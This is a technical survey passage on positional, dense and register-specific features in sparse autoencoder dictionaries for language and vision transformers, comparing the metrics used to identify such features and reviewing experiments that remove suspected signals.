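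The theorem's most important assumption is that the cue is the only stable part of the behavior. If reasoning also had its own direction in every example, that direction would be one more large coordinate, and the same calculation would preserve it. The theorem shows that sparse coding favors whatever is stable and low-dimensional, whether it is a cue or a concept. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as motivation for experiments in which they insert cue words into unrelated text and paraphrase the reasoning.

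## Counts of positional features in language-model dictionaries

About 0.2% of the features in one GPT-2 small dictionary are positional, yet in several others the three densest features are all positional. These findings are compatible because the 0.2% is a share of the whole dictionary, not just its densest features, and the dictionaries come from different layers. The count also depends on the statistic used to identify positional features, and researchers have used several.

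### Every possible input to one dictionary

Each input to Chughtai and Lau's GPT-2 dictionary is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. With 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and 128 positions in the training texts, there are about 6.4 million possible inputs, and Chughtai and Lau ran the dictionary on all of them. Every token therefore occurs exactly once at every position, which avoids a problem with counts on real text, where certain words tend to occur at certain positions.

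An SAE's encoder is linear up to the ReLU, so the value it computes for feature $i$ splits into a token part, a position part and a constant:

$$a_i(t,p) = u_i(t) + w_i(p) + c_i .$$

Chughtai and Lau expected one of the first two parts to be negligible for each feature, so that every feature would respond either to tokens or to positions. To find the positional ones, they averaged each feature's activation over all $V$ tokens at each position and took the highest average:

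$$s_i = \max_p \; \frac{1}{V}\sum_t f_i(t,p).$$

This position score fell off quickly after the top features, so Chughtai and Lau counted about 50 positional features out of 24,576. A feature that covers a range of positions isn't necessarily dense. One active at 10 of the 128 positions is active on about 8% of tokens, below the usual 10% threshold for dense features.

The score measures how active a feature gets, not how much its activity changes with position, so a feature with the same activation on every token would score highly despite having nothing to do with position. The average also gives a rare vocabulary entry as much weight as "the". Neither problem matters much when the top features are easy to inspect, as they were here, but both would matter in an automated count. Deeper layers also rule out a full enumeration, because each activation there depends on all the preceding tokens.

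The dictionary was trained on only the first 128 token positions and fails on later ones, although GPT-2 accepts texts of up to 1,024 tokens. At those later positions, its reconstruction error exceeds the error from substituting a random vector of similar length. Positional features become active again late in the text, as if the token were much earlier. Token features also become unreliable. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" is also active on the fragment "leep" late in a text.

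The formula above shows how this can happen. For an arrow feature, training keeps $w_i(p)$ small at the first 128 positions but does not constrain it at later ones. If $w_i(p)$ is large at position 500, it can push the sum above zero for a token unrelated to arrows. Someone who collected examples from long texts might conclude that the feature has two meanings, even though the second comes entirely from the dictionary's training. Chughtai and Lau suggest that a little extra training on longer texts might solve the problem. They also note that dictionaries for Pythia, a family of models with rotary embeddings, do not seem to have it.

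Length is one case of a broader problem with unfamiliar data. Dorrell derived conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data but violated them more as the test data became less similar.

### The densest features in GPT-2

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, examined a much later point in the same model. They trained TopK dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using texts of 64 tokens, and inspected the densest features by hand. The dictionaries differed in size and other settings, but the same features kept recurring:

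| Rank by density | Share of tokens on which it is active | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 40% | Increasingly active later in the text |
| 2 | about 35% | Increasingly active earlier in the text, except on the first token |
| 3 | about 30% | Very high activation on the first token |

Another recurring feature, active on about 20% of tokens, responds most strongly to repetitive sequences such as lists of dates or chess moves.

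The recurrence is good evidence that the positional features reflect something in GPT-2 and not an accident of one training run. The percentages are less informative. According to Gao and colleagues, the first two features would apparently be active more often if TopK did not cut off their lower values, so their densities depend partly on how many features each token is allowed.

The third feature is hard to classify by its firings, the tokens on which its activation is above zero. The first token is only 1.6% of a 64-token text, so a feature that is active on 30% of tokens must have about 95% of its firings elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found no pattern in these other firings, which are much weaker, and suspect interference from other signals that partly overlap with the first-token direction. On the first token, the activation is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. This narrow range fits the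 finding of Sun, Canziani and colleagues that, in other models, almost any token develops a massive activation when it comes first.

The first-token feature's top examples would all be first tokens, whereas a random sample of its firings would look like noise, so the usual way of interpreting a feature would give different answers depending on the sample. The first-token and repetition features also have partners that point in nearly the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues suspect a failure of optimization, in which the partner cancels unwanted activations of the denser feature. Dorrell gives another explanation for some pairs, which is that two opposite features can be the optimal code for a signal that varies in both directions.

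### Position within sentences and paragraphs

Position can also mean the distance from the last sentence or paragraph break. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues looked for features that track this distance in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model. They used the dictionaries from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, with about 16,000 features per layer. They tested only the dense features, so their results don't give the share of positional features in the whole dictionary.

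For each dense feature, they took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and projected the model's activation at every token onto the feature's decoder direction. They then compared this projection with the token's distance from the last period, from the last newline and from the start of the text. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces all values by their ranks and computes an ordinary correlation:

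$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(R_x, R_y)}{\sigma_{R_x}\,\sigma_{R_y}} .$$

Here $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the ranks of the projection and the distance. The result is 1 if the projection always rises with distance and −1 if it always falls, whether or not the relationship is linear. Sun and colleagues used the projection instead of the feature's activation because a direction can carry position information even when the activation is below the JumpReLU threshold.

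A feature counted as positional if $\rho$ was above 0.4 or below −0.4, a cutoff that separated visible groups of outliers from the other features. The cutoff is fairly permissive. For a feature that barely passes, a straight line accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks, so position predicts the feature's projection only weakly.

Features that track the start of a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while features that track the start of the text occurred throughout the model. In layer 5, for example, feature 4341 marks the beginnings of sentences, feature 8680 the beginnings of paragraphs, and feature 697 tracks position in the text. Some of these features are not purely positional. Feature 4341 is especially active on topic sentences, and an edit to the input suggests that feature 8680 tracks genuine paragraph breaks rather than newline characters.

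The sentence and paragraph classes are hard to separate because newlines often follow periods, and features that correlate with one tend to correlate with the other. When a feature passed several tests, Sun and colleagues assigned it to one class by a fixed order of priority, with text position first, sentence position second and paragraph position sixth of eight. This order affects the relative sizes of the classes, and any feature that passes the text-position test counts as positional, whatever other tests it passes.

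Some models also represent position within a line. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B for successive ranges of character positions. These features closely resemble the character-count features described earlier from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Gemma dictionary was a transcoder, which predicts an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation.

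### The other dense features

Density alone does not identify a positional feature. Sun and colleagues describe five other classes of dense feature, each with its own test:

| Class | Test | Where or how it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Context-binding | When steering along the feature changes the topic of the model's continuation, the change is in the expected direction more than 75% of the time | Middle layers |
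| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector's length lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the predicted token | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the feature most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Final layer |
| Meaningful-word | Knowing whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts the feature's activity with a score (AUC) above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | Early layers |
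| PC1-aligned | Cosine similarity with PC1 above 0.75 | As an opposite pair |

The context-binding features are hard to classify as concepts or artifacts. They come in opposite pairs, and each member stays active over long stretches of text about one subject, but the subject changes from text to text. A pair in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. An AI judge compared steered continuations with other passages that had activated the features. It found 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when those passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from different texts. The features seem to track content without representing any fixed concept. Sun and colleagues suggest that they mark whichever idea is currently active, but could not rule out that they represent a general property that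 is hard to describe.

The paper's figures imply that the final layer has about 105 dense features, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Of the layer's 114 alphabet features, 21 are dense, and these make up 20% of all the dense features. Nullspace features account for another 40% of the dense features. One pair of opposite nullspace features closely follows the model's uncertainty about the next token, and deleting the pair makes the predictions more confident.

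If the two classes do not overlap, they explain 60% of the dense features in the final layer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that overall they explained less than half of the dense features they studied. Their retraining experiments suggest that dense features generally come from the model's activations and not from the training procedure, but do not show what the unexplained ones track. Some could be positional in ways that a rank correlation cannot detect.

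### Position entropy and variance explained

A rank correlation works well for features that steadily rise or fall with position. It works badly for a feature that is active in the middle of a text, because the rise on one side offsets the fall on the other. Entropy avoids this problem by measuring how widely a feature's firings are spread over positions. If $q_p$ is the share of the firings that occur at position $p$, the position entropy is

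$$H = -\sum_p q_p \log_2 q_p .$$

The entropy of a feature's firings over token positions is zero if all the firings occur at one position. In texts of 128 tokens, it reaches its maximum of 7 bits if the firings are spread evenly across positions.

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, uses position entropy together with token entropy, the entropy of the tokens on which a feature is active. A feature counts as positional if its position entropy is low and its token entropy is high, meaning that it is active at few positions but on many different tokens. The second condition excludes features such as one for a word that usually opens a text, which would also have low position entropy. The paper applies the rule to individual features from a 4,096-feature dictionary for Pythia-70M but does not count how many features in the dictionary are positional.

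Its example is feature 2909, which has a token entropy of 6.32 bits, equivalent to being equally active on about 80 different tokens. Mendoza-Smith interprets it as a feature for the beginnings of sentences. But in every example shown, the highlighted token is the first one in the excerpt, such as "Deb" in a passage that begins with "Debbie Gregory", so it may be another first-token feature. A statistic can identify a feature as positional without showing which position it tracks.

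Entropy also depends on how often a feature is active. Five firings can have an entropy of at most 2.3 bits even if their positions are random, so a rare feature can look positional by chance. Another drawback is that entropy ignores the strength of each activation. If the weak firings of the first-token feature that Gao and colleagues found are spread evenly over the other 63 positions, its position entropy is 5.96 bits out of a possible 6, and it would hardly count as positional.

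The share of a feature's variance explained by position takes strength into account. It compares the variance of the feature's average activation at each position with the variance of all its activations:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid p]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} .$$

A share of 1 means position fully determines the activation, and a share of 0 means the average activation is the same at every position. If the weak firings of the first-token feature have an activation of about 1, its share is 0.94, even though only one in 19 of its firings is on the first token.

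The differences are easiest to see for four imaginary features in texts of 128 tokens, each with an activation of either 0 or 1:

| Active on | Position score | Rank correlation | Position entropy (bits) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first token only | 1 | −0.15 | 0 | 100% |
| Positions 40 to 60 | 1 | −0.17 | 4.4 | 100% |
| Position $p$ with probability $p/128$ | 1 | 0.58 | 6.7 | 33% |
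| A random half of all tokens | 0.5 | 0 | 7 | 0% |

A threshold of 0.4 on the rank correlation would select only the third feature and miss the two that position determines completely. A count based on entropy would include the first and perhaps the second, but entropy barely separates the third from the fourth. Only the variance share orders all four by how well position predicts their activity, so it most closely matches the definition of a positional feature.

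Across a whole dictionary, the variance share would also show how well position and content separate. If they separate cleanly, as Chughtai and Lau expected at the input of GPT-2, nearly every feature has a share close to 0 or 1. Many intermediate values could mean that features mix the two, but real text can also produce such values without any mixing. For example, if many documents open with "The", a feature for that word is more active at the first position than elsewhere, so position explains some of its variance. Separating the effects of position and content requires either a complete enumeration like Chughtai and Lau's or moving the same words to a different position.

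### Few features, many firings

Counting features treats each dictionary entry equally, however often it is active. The average number of active features per token, L0, is the sum of all the features' firing rates $r_i$. A group of features $S$ therefore accounts for this share of all firings:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} r_i}{L_0} .$$

The three densest GPT-2 features fire on about 40%, 35% and 30% of tokens, so on average about 1.05 of them are active per token. In a dictionary with 32,768 features and 32 active per token, one of the sizes that Gao and colleagues trained, these three would make up 0.009% of the features but 3.3% of the firings. The roughly 105 dense features in the final layer of Gemma 2 2B each fire on more than 10% of tokens, so together they contribute more than 10 active features to the average token.

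The concentration can be far greater when the inputs are similar. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined the features that were active while two models rated 1,600 summaries. Depending on the layer, between 182 and 213 of the 80,000 features in the dictionary for Qwen 3.5 were active on at least one summary, and 30% to 38% of these, or roughly 55 to 80 features, were active on almost all of them. The dictionary's nominal setting is 100 active features at a time, so this group would account for more than half of the firings but at most 0.1% of the entries. The proportion was lower for Gemma 3. These features are not necessarily positional, because the shared instructions or the task could also keep a feature active. But most of the features active on any one summary would also be active on almost all the others.

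Shares of variance can be even more uneven, because they depend on squared activations. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the vector for the first token is more than 10 times as long as the others, so its squared length is more than 100 times as large. In a 64-token text, the first token then contributes at least 100/163, or 61%, of the total squared length. A single first-token feature can account for much of that share unless the activations are rescaled beforehand.

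### Why no single rate applies

Positional features differ greatly between layers of the same model. GPT-2's input is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, and a dictionary can represent the position part with features that each cover a narrow range of positions. By layer 8, the most prominent positional features are two broad trends and a marker for the first token. Gemma 2 2B has sentence and paragraph features mainly in its early layers, while alphabet features become dense only in the last layer. A rate measured in the middle layers is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the first or last layers.

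The count also depends on the training objective. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a standard one trained on squared error and one trained to preserve the model's later computations and output. On a two-dimensional map of both sets of features, one region contained many features that were active only late in a text. This region held 91 features from the standard dictionary and 18 from the other. The difference fits the idea that squared error rewards representing position in more detail than the model's predictions require. The evidence is limited because the second dictionary could have positional features elsewhere on the map, and some features in the region responded to miscellaneous tokens.

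The count of dense features can rise sharply with the number of features allowed to be active at once, even when the model and objective stay the same. Gao and colleagues found that their GPT-2 dictionaries, trained on 768-dimensional activations, began to contain many dense features when about 256 features could be active at once, and especially at 512. At that point, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on most tokens, much as principal component analysis does.

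The percentage of features that are positional can change with dictionary size. If a dictionary of 131,072 features also had only 50 positional features, the rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.04%. If the extra features divided positions into narrower ranges, the rate could stay the same or rise. Chughtai and Lau predicted that the number of positional features would change in a regular way with dictionary size, but they studied only one size.

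Finally, the length of the sampled texts affects both the measured density of features and the measured reconstruction error. A feature that is active only on the first token has a density of 1.6% in texts of 64 tokens and 0.1% in texts of 1,024. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, *Gemma Scope* reports that reconstruction error rises rapidly from almost zero over the first few tokens, even when special tokens such as the beginning-of-sequence marker are excluded. For dictionaries trained on attention outputs, the error continues to rise until about the hundredth token. Gao and colleagues saw a similar increase in GPT-2 and suggested that later activations contain more features. For long documents, a sample of short texts would therefore overstate both the density of first-token features and the accuracy of the dictionary.

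## Counts of positional and register-specific features in vision dictionaries

Positional features are also rare in image models. In one dictionary of 3,840 features for an early layer of a vision transformer, about 20, or 0.5%, track the row or column of a patch. Features for special tokens can be more numerous, and a larger dictionary contains hundreds that are active only on register tokens. Many of these seem to represent content, such as the lighting of a photograph, so where a feature is active is not enough to tell whether it is an artifact.

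### Footprint entropy

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on a four-register version of DINOv2-B, a mid-sized DINOv2 model. The model represents each image as 261 tokens: 256 patches in a 16 × 16 grid, four registers, and a class token, whose final vector serves as a summary of the image. The SAE allowed eight active features per token and explained more than 88% of the variance in activations from 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. The researchers required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations so that separate training runs would agree more closely.

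A feature's footprint is its average activation at each of the 261 token positions. If $f_i(n,p)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $p$ in image $n$, the footprint over $N$ images is

$$\omega_i(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} f_i(n,p).$$

Dividing the footprint by its sum gives a share for each position. Footprint entropy measures how evenly these shares are spread, using the same formula as position entropy.

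A feature that is active at only one position has a share of 1 there, so its entropy is $-1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$. A feature with the same average activation at all 261 positions has a share of 1/261 at each, which gives $\log_2 261$, or 8.03 bits. Other patterns fall in between:

| Average activation | Footprint entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Class token only | 0 |
| Four registers equally | 2 |
| Leftmost column of patches | 4 |
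| Left half of the patches | 7 |
| Falls steadily from the top row to zero in the bottom row | 7.7 |
| All patches equally, but no registers or class token | 8 |
| All 261 tokens equally | 8.03 |

Unlike position entropy, footprint entropy gives strong activations more weight than weak ones. For the first-token feature in GPT-2, this weighting would lower the score from 5.96 bits to about 4.3 if the weak firings have an activation of 1. Chance also affects the scores less here than in a small sample, because the average feature in this dictionary fires about 91,000 times.

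The measure works best for features that activate in only a small part of the image. A feature that covers exactly half of the image scores 7 bits, close to the maximum, even if position fully determines its activation. At the top of the scale, a feature that never responds to special tokens and one that responds to all tokens differ by only 0.03 bits.

### Left, right and bottom

Most of the 32,000 features have high entropy, meaning they are not confined to a narrow set of positions. A smaller group are concentrated in narrow regions, such as the left or bottom edge of the image. Fel and colleagues also found three unusually dense features that are active across the whole dataset at fairly low strength and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

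Such broad features are consistent with how the model represents position across its layers. Linear classifiers could recover a patch's exact position almost perfectly in the early layers, but their accuracy collapsed after layer 8. By the final layers, the position signal had shrunk to roughly a plane, enough for one horizontal and one vertical coordinate. A dictionary with non-negative activations needs at least three features to reach every direction in a plane, which may be why there are three of these broad features.

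In early layers, dictionaries represent position in more detail. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the input to the third of 12 blocks in four models with absolute position embeddings. These models divide an image into a 14 × 14 grid. For each of the 196 patches, they kept the feature most selective for rows and the one most selective for columns. They defined row selectivity as a feature's average activation in its most active row divided by its average over the grid, so it is 1 for a uniform feature and 14 for one active in a single row.

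The same features ranked first for many patches, so each model had only 18 to 24 different top features. The main model had ten for rows and ten for columns. Nine of each covered bands of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together these bands tiled the grid in order. GPT-2's positional features similarly divide its input positions into ranges. Because rows and columns have separate features, 18 features, nine in each direction, can distinguish 81 regions.

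The 0.5% is a lower bound because the procedure counts a positional feature only if it is the most selective one for at least one patch. When Mannes and colleagues set all 20 features to zero, a linear classifier still identified the exact position of 22.9% of patches, compared with 99.7% before and 0.5% by chance. Adding back the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct raised accuracy to between 57% and 93% across the four models. Much of the position information therefore lies outside the dictionary, so counting features cannot capture it.

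The models rely on the signal that the row and column features carry, so these features are not by-products of training the SAE. Giving each patch the positional features of the patch at the same position in another image lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Swapping them between patches of the same image lowered it by 24 to 31 points more in the three models with a classifier. One such swap changed a model's prediction from a coffee pot to a water jug, although every pixel stayed the same.

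In four models with rotary embeddings, Mannes and colleagues found no comparable features. The average selectivity of the selected features was at most 3.4, compared with 5.2 to 9.8 in models with absolute embeddings. This evidence is limited because SAEs distorted the spatial structure of the rotary models' activations even when no features were removed. The rotary models do represent position, mostly near the border of the image. At the fifth block, linear classifiers identified the row or column of 95% to 100% of border patches but only 14% to 56% of interior ones. A dictionary for such a model might therefore have features for the edge of the image rather than for rows.

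Another problem with counts based on photographs is that content and position are correlated. Sky is usually at the top and ground at the bottom, and photographers tend to place the subject near the center. Suppose sky covers 60% of patches in the top row and this share falls steadily to zero in the bottom row. A feature active only on sky then has the same footprint, and the same entropy of 7.7 bits, as a positional feature whose activation falls steadily from top to bottom.

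The share of variance explained by position separates the positional feature, at 100%, from the sky feature, at about 16%. The sky feature's share is above zero only because of where sky tends to be in photographs. Fel and colleagues likewise list biases in the training photographs as a possible cause of the narrow footprints in their dictionary, along with leftover position signals and simple geometric patterns.

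Mannes and colleagues removed the correlation between image content and position when they measured spatial structure. They shuffled the contents of the patches just after the model had converted them to vectors, but left each position signal in place. Sky is then equally common in every row, so any remaining similarity between neighboring patches' activations must come from the position signal. The same shuffle could test whether a single feature follows the sky or stays at the top of the image.

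### Features for the class token and registers

Only one feature in the DINOv2-B dictionary is active exclusively on the class token, while hundreds are active exclusively on registers. If the dictionary's features were divided equally among token positions, the four registers would have about 490 and the class token about 123. By this rough comparison, the register count is about what we would expect, but the class-token count is surprisingly low.

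That feature is active on the class token of every image. Fel and colleagues link it to the token's position embedding and compare it to an ID or passport. It identifies the token and carries no information about the image. The class token also carries a summary of the image, but the dictionary must represent that summary with features that are also active on other tokens.

The register-only features are much more varied. The images that activate them most strongly share properties such as lighting style, motion blur, reflections through water, lens distortion or artistic style. These describe a whole image, and no single patch is the natural place to represent them.

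A feature can therefore be active only on registers and still represent something about the image. Footprint entropy cannot detect this because it averages over images. For example, two features might be active only on the first register, one in every image and the other only in the 1% of images that are blurred. Both have an entropy of zero, but only the first feature is positional. Position explains 100% of its variance but only about 1% of the blur feature's variance, because a token's position is little help in predicting whether the image is blurred.

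Where a feature is active can mislead in other ways too. The same dictionary contains features that are active everywhere except on the object they depend on. A heat map over the patches would be blank for register features.

The labels are tentative. Fel and colleagues say only that these features "seem to encode" global properties, and they chose the labels by looking at the images that activated each feature most. A feature whose top images were all taken underwater could track the reflections, the water or the color blue. Adding blur to a sharp photograph, or changing only its lighting, would test the labels more directly.

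Registers add little to what other tokens provide for recognizing objects. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the class token and the average patch vector of three DINOv2 models. Adding the registers to the input changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every case. This is compatible with registers holding features for lighting or blur, which would not help much to tell dog breeds apart.

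### Ablating register features

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm patches from layer 8 of DINOv2-small. The register activations came from a version of the model with registers, and the patch activations from a version without them. A vision-language model then captioned the patches where each feature was most active. The register features grouped into high-level semantic categories, while the high-norm features grouped into backgrounds and textures.

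To measure importance, they set the five most active features to zero and recorded how far the cosine similarity between the original and altered representations fell. They repeated this with the five least active features, and with SAEs trained on all of each model's tokens:

| SAE trained on | Drop after removing top five | Drop after removing bottom five |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
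| High-norm patches | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |

Varma and colleagues conclude from the first column that register features are about 150 times more important than high-norm features for keeping the representation stable.

The second column makes it hard to attribute the damage to the particular features removed. If the damage came from losing what the most active features represent, removing the least active ones should cause a much smaller drop. Instead, the two drops differ by about one percentage point.

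The setup may explain some of this. The paper describes its SAEs as having an L1 penalty in the methods section and exactly six active features per token in a figure caption. If six features are active, the top five and the bottom five share at least four, so the two tests are nearly the same. If the bottom five include inactive features, setting those to zero changes nothing, and some of the drop must come from replacing the token with the SAE's reconstruction. For the SAEs trained on special tokens, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals. None of the four conditions inserts a reconstruction with all its features intact, which would measure the damage from the replacement alone.

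Varma and colleagues replaced whole registers with their average values, one at a time. Replacing one register lowered the similarity by only about 0.01, but replacing a second caused a drop of about 0.50. After this failure, the same five features dominated in every image. They infer that the size of the drop depends mainly on whether enough registers still work, not on the meaning of the removed features. On this reading, the 48% is evidence that the model needs its registers, not that register features are semantic concepts.

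The comparison with high-norm patches changes the model as well as the token type. In the two all-token controls, removing five features did 12 times as much damage in the model with registers as in the model without them, which suggests how much the change of model matters. Dividing each result by its own control reduces the ratio from about 155 to about 13. This may overcorrect, since the control for the model with registers includes the registers themselves, but the effect of token type could still be far smaller than 150-fold.

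A more basic difficulty is that DINOv2-small may have no real high-norm patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no outliers in its output norms, which agrees with Darcet and colleagues' observation that such outliers occur only in larger DINOv2 models. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms at layer 8, but a percentage cutoff always selects some patches, whether or not they stand out. The 0.31% drop may therefore describe ordinary patches with slightly larger norms than the rest. Varma and colleagues also trained SAEs for other layers and for two larger models, but have not yet run the same analysis on them. Until someone does, the result for high-norm patches should not be applied to large models.

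### What high-norm patches contain

Accounts of high-norm patches conflict. Darcet and colleagues argue that they store information about the whole image, and Varma and colleagues that they carry texture and background structure. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, note that earlier work also disagrees on whether such patches contain global information or none.

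The evidence for texture is the weakest, even setting aside the choice of model. The captions describe the image region under a high-norm patch. Such patches tend to lie in uniform background, so their captions would mention background and texture regardless of what the vectors contained.

The location of a high-norm patch is also partly accidental. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) cropped the same image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch. In CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on images and captions, the high norms often moved to different parts of the image. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found two or three tokens per image with extreme norms in CLIP and DINOv2. When they masked these tokens, others took over in a roughly fixed order. If another patch can take over the role, the first patch's content is unlikely to explain its high norm.

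Baxevanakis and colleagues tested the idea of global information across architectures. They labeled the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers and trained linear models to recover three things from a single token, namely its position, its pixels and the class of the image:

| Model | Position accuracy, ordinary / outlier | Pixel error, ordinary / outlier | Class accuracy, ordinary / outlier |
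|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

The first three models are ordinary vision transformers with clear outliers, and their results agree with those of Darcet and colleagues on two of the three tests. Outlier tokens were about 10 to 18 percentage points better than other tokens for identifying the class and much worse for reconstructing pixels. They clearly lost position information only in DINOv2-G, the largest model. In DINOv2-small, which has no real outliers, the two kinds of token were almost equally good for classification, as expected.

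Swin and PVT, hierarchical transformers that merge neighboring patches in deeper layers, do not follow the pattern. In Swin-S, outliers were slightly better for both pixels and classes. In PVT-b2, they were worse for both but gave perfect position accuracy. A classifier could score 100% if the outliers always occurred at the same place, so the perfect score may reflect where they form rather than what their vectors encode.

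Results from image models outside the transformer family are also mixed. In *Norm or Direction?* (2026), classification with MambaOut worked best using only the 5% of tokens with the largest norms and got worse as more tokens were added. Classification with VMamba improved as more tokens were added, which suggests that its class information is spread more widely over the image.

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Chen and colleagues define artifact tokens as patches whose vectors do not fit the local content of the image. These tokens had unusually high norms in DINOv2 and one version of CLIP, but unusually low norms in OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP. Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches in DINOv2-L that receive a lot of attention but do not have a high norm. Studies may therefore examine different patches in the same model, depending on whether they select tokens by norm, attention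 or visual appearance.

In ordinary vision transformers with clear outliers, the evidence suggests, on balance, that high-norm patches hold global information. They contain more information about what is in the image than ordinary patches do, and less about their own pixels. The model does not necessarily need to get the global information from these patches, because the class token and other patches may also contain it.

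### How many features high-norm patches take up

Ro and colleagues used their shifted crops to test individual features. They trained SAEs on the final layer of three CLIP models and compared each feature's activations in the region where the two crops overlap. The pixels there are identical, but each patch has a different position and slightly different surroundings in each crop. The score is the average distance activation must move to turn one activation map into the other, divided by the grid's diagonal. A feature for fur should stay on the fur and score close to zero.

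Most features had low scores, but a large minority did not:

| CLIP model | Dictionary size | Features with high scores | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 24,576 | 7,247 | 29% |
| L/14 | 32,768 | 4,881 | 15% |
| L/14, higher resolution | 32,768 | 10,445 | 32% |

As a group, the high-scoring features were 19 to 64 times more active on high-norm patches than on others. They seem to track the signal that jumps around the image when the crop moves.

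A count of positional features would find different features from these. In the B/16 model, which has a 14 × 14 grid, a feature tied to one position would move one patch diagonally relative to the content. Its score would be 1/13, or about 0.08, which is below the 0.14 threshold that Ro and colleagues set for a high score, so the test would class a purely positional feature as stable, along with features for fur. The exact shares also depend on that threshold, which they chose for each model from the shape of the distribution, and each score uses only five images.

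Removing the high-scoring features from the patch vectors raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points in all three models. In the higher-resolution model, removing the stable features instead also raised accuracy, from 80.7% to 82.9%, so what remained was very informative about the class. Both groups contain this information, so a classifier can do without either one.

It is harder to explain why there are thousands of these features. Jiang and colleagues accounted for the high norms in a similar model with only a handful of register neurons, and each one they examined was active at all the high-norm positions. A signal with so few sources does not seem to require a third of a dictionary. The features might represent the many different things that a high-norm patch can encode about an image. Ro and colleagues' examples are inconclusive, since some of these features have top images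 that are related to each other and others do not. Alternatively, many of the features could be tiles of one dominant direction. Training a second dictionary on the same activations would help decide between these explanations.

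## Experiments that remove a suspected signal and retrain the dictionary

Counting features can show that a dictionary has dense or positional ones, but not whether they come from the network or from the dictionary's training. Removal experiments test this by deleting a signal from the activations, training a new dictionary on the rest, and checking which features disappear. Sun and colleagues, who classified the dense features of Gemma 2 2B, deleted every direction that a dictionary's dense features used. Delisle and Tan deleted only PC1 and compared dictionaries from separate training runs. In these experiments, dense features reflected real signals in the model, but many of the features ranked as most important were accidents of training. These results are compatible because a dictionary can represent a real signal with arbitrary features.

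### Deleting the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on the last of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, using a billion tokens of web text. They then identified the subspace spanned by the dense features, meaning every vector that some combination of those features can produce. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, deleting it from an activation $x$ gives

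$$x' = x - QQ^\top x .$$

A second dictionary, trained on activations from which the subspace spanned by the dense features had been deleted, learned almost no dense features. A third dictionary served as a control. It was trained on activations from which the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features had been deleted, and it still learned many dense features. This held at both dictionary sizes tested, 16,384 and 32,768 features.

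If training produced dense features regardless of the data, new ones should have formed in the remaining directions. None did, which is good evidence that the signal is in the model. Longer training does not remove dense features, since their number levels off within the first 100,000 steps. One weakness is that the control matches the number of deleted features but not the amount of variance removed. Dense features are active far more often than ordinary ones, so deleting them probably removed more variance than the control did.

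The experiment does not show that each dense feature is a meaningful unit. Suppose a model has two dense signals, position along a direction $p$ and uncertainty along a direction $q$. A dictionary could learn features along $p+q$ and $p-q$ instead. Deleting their subspace would remove both signals, and no dense features would return, just as if the dictionary had learned $p$ and $q$. But neither learned feature would track position or uncertainty alone. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Because dense features are so often active together, sparsity does little to make a dictionary separate them correctly.

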